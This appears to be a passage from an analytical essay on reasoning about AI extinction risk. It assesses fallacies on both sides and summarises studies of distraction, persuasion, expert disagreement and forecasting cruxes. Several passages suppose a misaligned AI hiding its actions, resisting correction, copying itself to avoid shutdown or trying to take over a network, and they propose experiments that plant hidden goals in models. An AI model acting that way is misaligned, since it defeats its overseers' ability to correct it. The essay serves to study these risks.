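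Some AI enthusiasts say that Coxon's warning is part of a plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Critics have therefore accused both those who raise the alarm and those who play it down of serving the industry. If somebody stands to profit whichever side is right, pointing out the profit cannot show which side is right.

### "It is science fiction" and "it is a cult"

The Spectator's heading for *The end is nigh*, Ball's (2025) review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, described the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi". Prospect traces fear of artificial beings to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity.

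An idea's appearance in fiction does not make it false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, about three decades before anyone built one. The long history of stories about machine rebellion is still a reason for caution, because people may mistake a familiar scene for a likely one. Someone who expects a rebellion only because films have shown one has no argument. But Yudkowsky and Soares give other reasons, which a critic has to address.

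The comparison with a cult is also common. *Big bang, low bar* cites a Washington Post article quoting critics who say that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Townhall reproduces a post linking Coxon to an "EA cult", meaning effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The insult does reflect a reasonable concern about independence. Coxon spent part of his young adulthood among London's "rationalists", a community in which AI risk is a frequent subject, and some of the groups that spread his warning have funders connected to effective altruism. People who read the same essays, share friends and depend on the same funders are not independent witnesses, so the agreement of fifty of them might be little better as evidence than the agreement of five. These ties weaken the evidence from their agreement, but they don't reveal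 a mistake in anything they have written.

### "The people who build it are afraid"

It is also a mistake to accept a warning just because of who gives it. Marks wrote of Anthropic that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior staff know frightening things that junior staff don't. But people who were worried about AI from the start may also have been more likely to join Anthropic early and rise within it. Comparing companies might help separate these explanations. Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, which suggests that a company's culture affects how worried its staff are.

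Hubinger's statements show where a builder's expertise is most useful. He leads the research that is supposed to keep AI systems under control, so he is an excellent source for the claim that Anthropic has no plan for a superintelligence. He is also well placed to judge current models, which he considers low risk. But his figure of more than 10 per cent is about machines that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so much on the risk from such machines that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Appealing to experts therefore cannot settle the matter unless there is some way to tell which of them to trust.

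Some people doubt that AI developers fear AI, because the developers keep building it. Actions are evidence of belief, but the evidence here is weak. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. A company that believed this would keep building whether or not it was afraid. Even if the argument is bad and the developers are hypocrites, they could be right about the danger, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about lung cancer.

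### The Distraction Argument

Other critics object to the effects of the warnings. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
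2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts people from those harms.

Even if this argument is sound, it does not show that the risk is small. A fire alarm in a hospital distracts doctors from their patients whether or not there is a fire. Someone who concludes that AI will not cause extinction because talking about extinction does harm is appealing to consequences, the fallacy of judging whether a claim is true by whether believing it would be good. Someone who argued that the risk must be high because believing so makes developers more careful would make the same mistake.

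The argument is more useful for deciding what to discuss and what to spend money on. But that decision depends partly on how large the existential risk is. A good deal of distraction might be worth accepting if the risk is 5 per cent, but even a little is too much if the risk is negligible. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, avoids this question by contrasting existential risks with "actual risks". That wording assumes existential risks are not actual, which is what the two sides disagree about.

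Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

- Investment in generative AI did rise, to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and extra money could pay for work on present harms too.
- Technology executives are prominent in policy debates. But executives in the tobacco and energy industries were too, and they usually played dangers down.
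- AI companies still respond to present harms, at least when their brands suffer. Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.
- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

They also question the second premise, because attention to one danger need not take attention away from another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might prioritize cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

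These are good objections to the claim that the distraction is large and certain, but much of the evidence consists of single examples from 2023 and 2024. By late 2026 politicians had proposed a law and an international compact on losing control of AI, which makes it easier to argue that legislators are thinking about future systems. A critic would still have to show that they neglected present harms as a result. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose. That is evidence against a collapse in attention to present harms, but interest might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction.

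### Testing for distraction

An experiment can avoid this last problem by comparing people who have just read about extinction with similar people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three such experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through an online survey service, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice.

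Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

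The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The correction matters because anyone who makes dozens of comparisons will find some differences by chance.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
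|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe and, in the first experiment, immediate harm as well. This fits the thesis of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one concern about AI tends to strengthen others. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

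One result from the second experiment points the other way. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more cautious claim than their title. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

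The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the Distraction Argument as a whole, which is largely about executives, legislators and money. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose. The experiments also didn't measure the effects of years of coverage, or how foundations and governments divide their budgets. To study those, researchers would have to compare hearings, laws and grants before and after surges of interest in extinction, and work out what else had changed at the same time.

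### Coffee, trains and the end of the world

Many sceptics point out that people have feared new technologies before and been wrong. algon33's *The doomers were right* gives a typical version of the argument, which includes fears that television would stop people reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order. LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. In a public debate in 2023, he also mentioned Socrates' objections to writing and an old belief that passengers on a train going 50 kilometres an hour could not breathe.

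In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to explain why anyone would find it convincing. One mistaken fear shows only that fears can be mistaken. He compares the argument to saying that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. If the coffee story is meant to remind people that most fears come to nothing, whoever tells it has to show that most do, and there are many counterexamples. People worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned large numbers of them. Even the fear of coffee houses had some basis. Kings feared that revolutions would start there, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise revolutions.

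Alexander found a similar argument on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had admired this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible. But the story is also a single example, and many things that experts call impossible, such as perpetual motion, really are impossible.

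Ben Landau-Taylor gives a much stronger version of the sceptics' argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026. He leaves out coffee and trains and considers only popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation. The first came after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Later predictions concerned worldwide radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution and global warming. His argument runs roughly as follows:

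1. For a century, large numbers of people have believed that some technology would soon destroy civilisation, and none has.
2. These beliefs spread in a similar way. Intellectuals described an extreme that was possible in principle, some of them argued on weak assumptions that it was near, and journalists and activists dropped the qualifications.
3. Fear of AI is spreading in the same way.

He concludes that widespread alarm, even with respected names and elaborate graphs attached, is poor evidence that an AI catastrophe is near.

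This does not commit the genetic fallacy, because Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. He also agrees that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. He reasonably wants readers to insist on a complete argument, including the step from "possible in principle" to "soon". But he also says that, without their weak assumptions, the forecasts about AI amount to a feeling among experts that it will happen soon. He can't establish that from the history of other alarms, only by examining the forecasts themselves.

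He combines the two kinds of evidence well when he discusses nuclear winter. He says that the scientists who devised the models openly wanted to frighten world leaders, which is a reason to check their work carefully. He then cites oil fires in 1991 and wildfires in 2017 whose smoke did not behave as the models had predicted. The smoke's behavior is much better evidence against the models than the scientists' motives are, and it is a specific objection that researchers who still defend the models can answer.

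### Missing disasters and disasters that people prevented

LeCun's list includes writing, printing and trains because the fears about them turned out to be wrong, so it leaves out asbestos, which did turn out to be dangerous. The list shows only that people overestimate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying this to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which is what the argument is meant to show. This mistake is a form of survivorship bias, drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some test while overlooking the ones that failed it.

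Landau-Taylor mostly avoids this flaw because he chooses his cases by what people predicted, not by how things turned out. But a different kind of survivorship bias might affect him, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Suppose 200 planets each face five dangerous technologies. On half of them, each technology has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and about 33 of these 100 planets survive all five. On the other half, the chance is 0.1 per cent per technology, and nearly all the planets survive. Historians on every surviving planet will record five false alarms, however dangerous the technologies were.

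There are two good replies. The first is that a planet is about three times as likely to survive if its technologies are the safer kind, so survival seems to be some evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to human extinction. The second reply is that most of the predictions Landau-Taylor discusses were about the collapse of civilisation, which would have left survivors. If famine had destroyed industrial society in the 1970s, there would still be people alive to know about it.

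A prediction can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they would have treated the year as 1900. The fault, known as Y2K, was real, and according to ITWeb, dealing with it took substantial repair work, testing and coordination. Some people now remember Y2K as a false alarm because little went wrong on the day, but this overlooks the failures that the repairs prevented. How much of the work was needed is less clear, because some countries and small businesses that did far less also had few problems, though they may have benefited from repairs that software companies had made for everyone.

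Pollution is a clearer case. The Palladium essay counts it among the failed predictions and credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving it. But it also says that most wealthy countries made industry adopt the improvements during the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Someone who predicts disaster unless factories clean up their waste is not wrong if the factories then clean it up. Warnings about AI are usually conditional too, since they concern what will happen if companies build a superintelligence with current methods.

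People can abuse this defence by claiming that they prevented every disaster that didn't happen. They should have to name the preventive work and show that it dealt with the cause. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Better crops did a great deal to prevent it, but farmers were already planting them when the book came out, so Ehrlich can claim little credit.

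Baldwin was wrong that bombers would end civilisation, but they did devastate London, Dresden and Tokyo. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. If the worst predictions about AI prove wrong in the same way, the outcome could still be terrible.

### What a track record is worth

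Past alarms are most useful as a starting estimate, which more specific evidence can then raise or lower. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for making such an estimate from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Apart from global warming, which is still under way, Landau-Taylor's main examples come to about six alarms, none of which came true. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, that the next alarm will come true. Six false alarms are therefore too few to establish that the risk from the seventh is tiny. But 12.5 per cent is not a serious estimate of the risk from AI, because the rule starts by treating every possible rate of disaster as equally likely, which is very pessimistic. Counting roughly a hundred major inventions instead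 lowers the figure to about 1 per cent, so people who cite the record have to defend their choice of what to count.

Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, that AI will cause a catastrophe. If they then find evidence that is ten times as likely to appear when AI will cause a catastrophe as when it won't, the odds become 10 to 49 and the estimate rises to about 17 per cent. If the evidence is ten times as likely to appear when AI is safe, the estimate falls to about 0.2 per cent. Strong evidence about how AI systems behave can therefore outweigh the record of past warnings in either direction. Someone who has only that record should stay near 2 per cent, even if many newspapers are running stories about doom.

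People who are worried about AI often say that it is unlike any earlier technology. Every technology is different in some way, so the difference matters only if it affects why the earlier alarms proved false. Societies noticed the smog and cleaned it up, and they rebuilt their cities after the war. In both cases they had time to respond, and nothing they were dealing with tried to hide from them or stop them. This record is reassuring if people can correct dangerous AI systems in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence if a misaligned system would hide what it was doing and resist correction.

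## How to correct a bad argument and keep the concern

Showing that an argument is fallacious settles less than people often suppose. If someone says that an AI model must be dangerous because its name sounds sinister, the argument is worthless, but the model may still be dangerous. Anyone who concludes that it is safe commits the fallacy fallacy, which goes like this:

1. If this argument is sound, its conclusion is true.
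2. This argument is not sound.
3. Therefore, its conclusion is false.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because a claim can be true for reasons nobody in the conversation has mentioned. Refuting one side's argument also doesn't prove the other side right. "They only predict the next word" is a bad reason to think language models are harmless, but they might still be harmless.

### When a refutation should lower confidence

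How far a refutation should change someone's mind depends on how much the refuted argument had changed it. Suppose someone starts with a 2 per cent estimate of the risk of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 49. They then accept two independent arguments, one that multiplies the odds by ten and one that doubles them. The odds are now 20 to 49, and the estimate is 29 per cent. If the weaker argument turns out to be bad, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent. If the stronger one does instead, it should fall to 4 per cent. Even if both fail, it should only return to 2 per cent, because refuting an argument removes what that argument added.

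Refuting one argument can weaken others that share a premise with it. Five arguments for catastrophe might all assume that AI systems will pursue their goals persistently, and good evidence against that assumption would weaken all five.

If able people have spent years looking for a good argument for a claim and every one they offer fails, that can be evidence that there is no good argument to find. A single bad argument from a stranger online is hardly any evidence of this, because people often defend true claims badly.

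### Five steps for repairing an argument

A critic who wants to know whether anything in a bad argument is worth keeping can work through five steps:

1. Restate the argument so that its author would accept the restatement.
2. Supply the implicit premises.
3. Find the faulty step.
4. Ask what true claim the author may be reaching for.
5. Rebuild the argument on that claim.

The first step, before any criticism, is to restate the position so clearly and fairly that its holder would find no fault with the restatement. This advice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who drew on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that people sometimes confuse such a restatement with a "steel man", an improved version of the opponent's argument. An improved version also misrepresents what the opponent said, so improvements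 belong in the fifth step, where the critic can present them as suggestions.

Younis also ran three experiments in which participants read exchanges about charitable giving. One speaker restated the other's position accurately, distorted it, or did not restate it. Distorting the position made the speaker seem less trustworthy and less reasonable.

Critics can't always ask an author whether they have reconstructed an argument correctly. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, reconstructed arguments that are common in popular media without tying each one to a particular person. This avoids misrepresenting any individual, but it also means no single author can confirm the reconstruction, so it helps to check it against several real examples.

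In the second step, several premises may fill the same gap, and the critic should choose the most plausible. The third step has to meet the standard for a fair charge, which includes naming the step in the argument that fails. The fourth step is partly guesswork. Sometimes there is no true claim to find, and the critic should then drop the argument.

### "Safety testing cannot catch everything, so it is theatre"

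This invented argument comes from someone who thinks AI safety work is mostly for show. The word to ask about is "theatre". Suppose the author explains that it means a performance that makes companies look responsible without making anyone safer. With its implicit premise, the argument is:

1. No safety test catches every dangerous model.
2. A test that misses some dangerous models makes nobody safer. (Implicit)

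The conclusion is that safety testing makes nobody safer. Premise 1 is true, but premise 2 fails the comparative test, because an imperfect test can still stop some dangerous releases that would go ahead without it.

But people rarely call something theatre just because it is imperfect. The author may have noticed that companies run tests, find problems and release their models anyway. Tests like that would protect nobody, however accurate they were. A better argument starts from there:

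1. A safety test protects people only if its results, or the prospect of them, change what somebody does.
2. At this company, neither the results nor the prospect of them changes what anybody does.

It follows that this company's tests protect nobody. The words "or the prospect of them" matter because developers who know a test is coming may make a model safer beforehand.

The company's records would provide most of the evidence. Suppose 12 of its models had bad test results over two years. If the company fixed or withheld ten of them, premise 2 is false. If it released all 12 unchanged and on schedule, premise 2 looks much stronger, though researchers would still have to ask developers whether they had made changes before the tests. If there were no bad results, either the models were safe or the tests were poor. To find out which, researchers could slip in models they had deliberately trained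 to misbehave and see how many the testers caught.

The repaired argument concerns one company instead of all testing. The author might now ask for a rule that forces companies to act on bad results, which would be much more useful than abolishing the tests.

### "We cannot prove it safe, so it will kill us"

The second invented argument comes from someone who fears superintelligence. The critic should first ask whether "will" means certainty. Suppose the author settles for "very probably":

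1. Nobody can prove that a superintelligence would be safe.
2. If nobody can prove that something is safe, it will very probably kill everyone. (Implicit)

The conclusion that a superintelligence would very probably kill everyone depends on premise 2, which is that anything nobody can prove safe will very probably kill everyone. That premise is false. Nobody can prove that next year's flu will be mild, but it will very probably not kill everyone.

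The author might really mean the precautionary argument, which is a recommendation and doesn't need a prediction. But suppose the author does want to make a prediction. The true claim behind it may be that developers' ways of controlling AI are getting worse at keeping up with what it can do. The rebuilt argument is:

1. Training sometimes gives AI systems goals that their developers did not intend.
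2. The more capable a system is, the less likely developers are to find and correct such goals.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would be able to kill everyone, and might have a reason to.

The conclusion is that building a superintelligence with current methods carries a serious risk of killing everyone. This is weaker than "it will kill us" but still alarming, and its premises can be investigated.

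Researchers could test premise 2 by planting hidden goals in a series of increasingly capable models. A separate team, not told what the goals are, would try to find and remove them. If the team succeeded with 90 per cent of the first generation of models, 70 per cent of the second and 40 per cent of the third, the premise would look right. If its success rate stayed near 90 per cent, the author should become less worried. Steady success wouldn't disprove the premise, though, because planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, and a future system may differ sharply from all the models in the series.

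Premise 3 is harder to test. Researchers could let AI agents try to take over a sealed-off copy of a real computer network while human experts defend it. If the agents kept failing, that would be some evidence against the premise, but defending a network is only a small part of defending the world.

Planting misbehaviour in models would help evaluate both repaired arguments. Someone who thinks safety testing is theatre and someone who expects extinction therefore have good reason to ask for similar experiments, although their original slogans seem unrelated.

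### What podcast guests leave unsaid

Most real arguments about AI also have implicit premises. Koçak and colleagues examined nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke it down into conclusions and premises. A third model compared their work and produced the final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions, and the arguments for 76 per cent of them had at least one implicit premise.

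Koçak and colleagues sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. Guests stated more than 90 per cent of their facts and forecasts openly, but left about a third of their causal claims and around 40 per cent of their definitions and value judgements implicit. Someone looking for a missing premise should therefore check early for a word the author never defined, such as "theatre", or a value the author took for granted.

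To find out what people disagree about, the models compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs. The models then looked for the premises that clashed, and counted a clash as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other clash. The table shows how common each type of claim was among the premises and among the root disagreements. Definitions make up the small remainder.

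| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causal claims and forecasts. People on both sides mostly agree that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about what AI will do and why. This is encouraging, because researchers can test causal claims and eventually check forecasts against what happened.

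Knowing the root of a disagreement can also keep people from arguing about the wrong thing. Yann LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of gradual improvement, while Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to perpetual motion. They could argue about which comparison is better, but according to the analysis, that dispute would end if they agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

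The study covers only guests on a single podcast that leans towards science and technology. Most of the pairs never debated each other, so some of the clashes might have turned out to be misunderstandings in a real conversation. Koçak and colleagues also don't judge whether any premise is true or any argument sound.

The 76 per cent figure depends on what the models inferred, because they assumed each speaker was coherent and supplied whatever premises the argument needed. If a speaker had simply made a bad inference, the models might have added a premise the speaker would have rejected. That is why the first repair step is to ask for the author's agreement.

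Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But the arguments came from the same 30 summaries the students had used to check an earlier version, so the result may partly reflect improvements made with those summaries in mind. The students checked only the extraction, not the later sorting of disagreements into types.

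### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records and two of them experts in the field. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI. They read, made forecasts and talked online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

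The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

Participants also looked for cruxes, in the form of questions that events would mostly answer by 2030. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 20 per cent, and would raise this to 30 per cent if AI developed a certain dangerous ability by 2030 or lower it to 15 per cent if it didn't. That question is a crux for them. (To be consistent, they must think there is a one in three chance that the ability will appear.)

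One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. But the participants' forecasts implied that answering this kind of question would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. This is not very surprising, because the groups would not have been so far apart if they had agreed that one question would settle the matter and agreed on its likely answer.

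The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A result that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other. The break-in of July 2026 is close to the kind of event the sceptics had in mind, so repeating the project now might shift opinions more.

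The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This fits the podcast study's finding that people disagree mostly about forecasts and causes. The project had only 22 participants, many recruited through the funder's contacts and the effective altruism community, so it can't show how common these views are.

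People can look for cruxes without spending eight weeks on it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes instructions for language models that would work just as well for people. The model lists four to eight smaller questions on which the main one depends and picks out those that reasonable forecasters would answer differently. It then writes each as a neutral question of fact with two contradictory answers, and focuses on those that would change the forecast most. The last step matters because people can disagree strongly about a question that doesn't affect their conclusion. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI's near-term economic effects, a favourite topic of debate, did not seem to be a strong crux.

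### Does exposing a fallacy change minds?

Psychologists at the University of Erfurt tested this in six online experiments with 1,773 participants, five about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants read or heard someone attacking the scientific view. In some groups nobody answered, and in others an advocate for science gave the facts, named the misleading technique, or did both. For instance, when a speaker demanded a vaccine that was 100 per cent safe, the advocate said that no medical product meets that standard and called the demand an "impossible expectation", which is another name for the nirvana fallacy.

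Naming the technique reduced the damage to people's attitudes and intentions by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect. Giving the facts worked about as well, and doing both had no clear further benefit. The replies did not backfire among people who already distrusted vaccines. But the audience usually still had a less favourable view than before, and the experiments measured only the immediate effect.

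These results may not carry over to AI risk. The evidence that vaccines are safe and effective is overwhelming, so people who resisted the speaker were right. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence. An audience that learns to reject "impossible expectations" might also reject a sound argument that some risk is too high. A false accusation of fallacy might also be as persuasive as a fair one.

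Facts also seem to matter a great deal in private conversations. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,300 people on how talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not instructed to persuade, reduced belief by about 12 points. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Of the changes tested, only removing the facts seemed likely to reduce the effect by more than half. This is a reason to correct an argument about AI with evidence as well as the name of a fallacy.

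Another approach, called inoculation, is to warn people about misleading arguments before they hear them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a simple, related method. Some participants received a general warning before talking with an AI that tried to change their minds, and others did not. In one study, a third group also learned the AI's motives. As the title indicates, the warning helped protect people from political persuasion. But a general warning doesn't identify bad arguments, so it could also make people resist good ones.

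Research on analogies gives reason for caution when using the test for proving too much. *"Rebuttal" analogy* (Whaley and Holloway, 1996) identified the use of analogy to rebut an opponent as a distinct form of argument. Two later experiments compared messages that used such analogies with versions that made the same case without one. In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), audiences thought people who used the analogies were less ethical and less competent. *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages* (Whaley and Wagner, 2000) found that audiences also liked them less, but attitudes towards the message did not differ significantly.

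A rebuttal by analogy can sound like an insult even when it is logically sound. Someone who hears that their view of AI is like believing no machine could be larger than a person may feel mocked. A critic who wants to persuade that person might do better to state the general rule behind the view first, ask whether the person accepts it, and only then offer the counterexample.

### The missing experiment on AI risk

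None of these experiments tested corrections to arguments about AI risk, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The closest studies measured how the arguments themselves affect people.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

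The audience at the Harvard event changed its mind more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The study had no comparison group, and Nate Soares, who gave the talk, was one of its two authors. The rise shows that the event persuaded people, at least for an hour or so, but not that they had become better at judging arguments.

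A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether correcting a bad argument preserves the concern behind it. Participants would read a bad argument, such as the one that calls safety testing theatre. One group would get no reply, a second would get a reply identifying the false premise, and a third would get that reply and the repaired argument. Everyone would then judge new good and bad arguments from both sides. If participants who saw the fallacy exposed rejected good arguments as often as bad ones, the correction would only have made them more suspicious. If those who also saw the repaired argument rejected the bad one but still wanted to know whether companies act on their test results, the correction would have preserved the concern.
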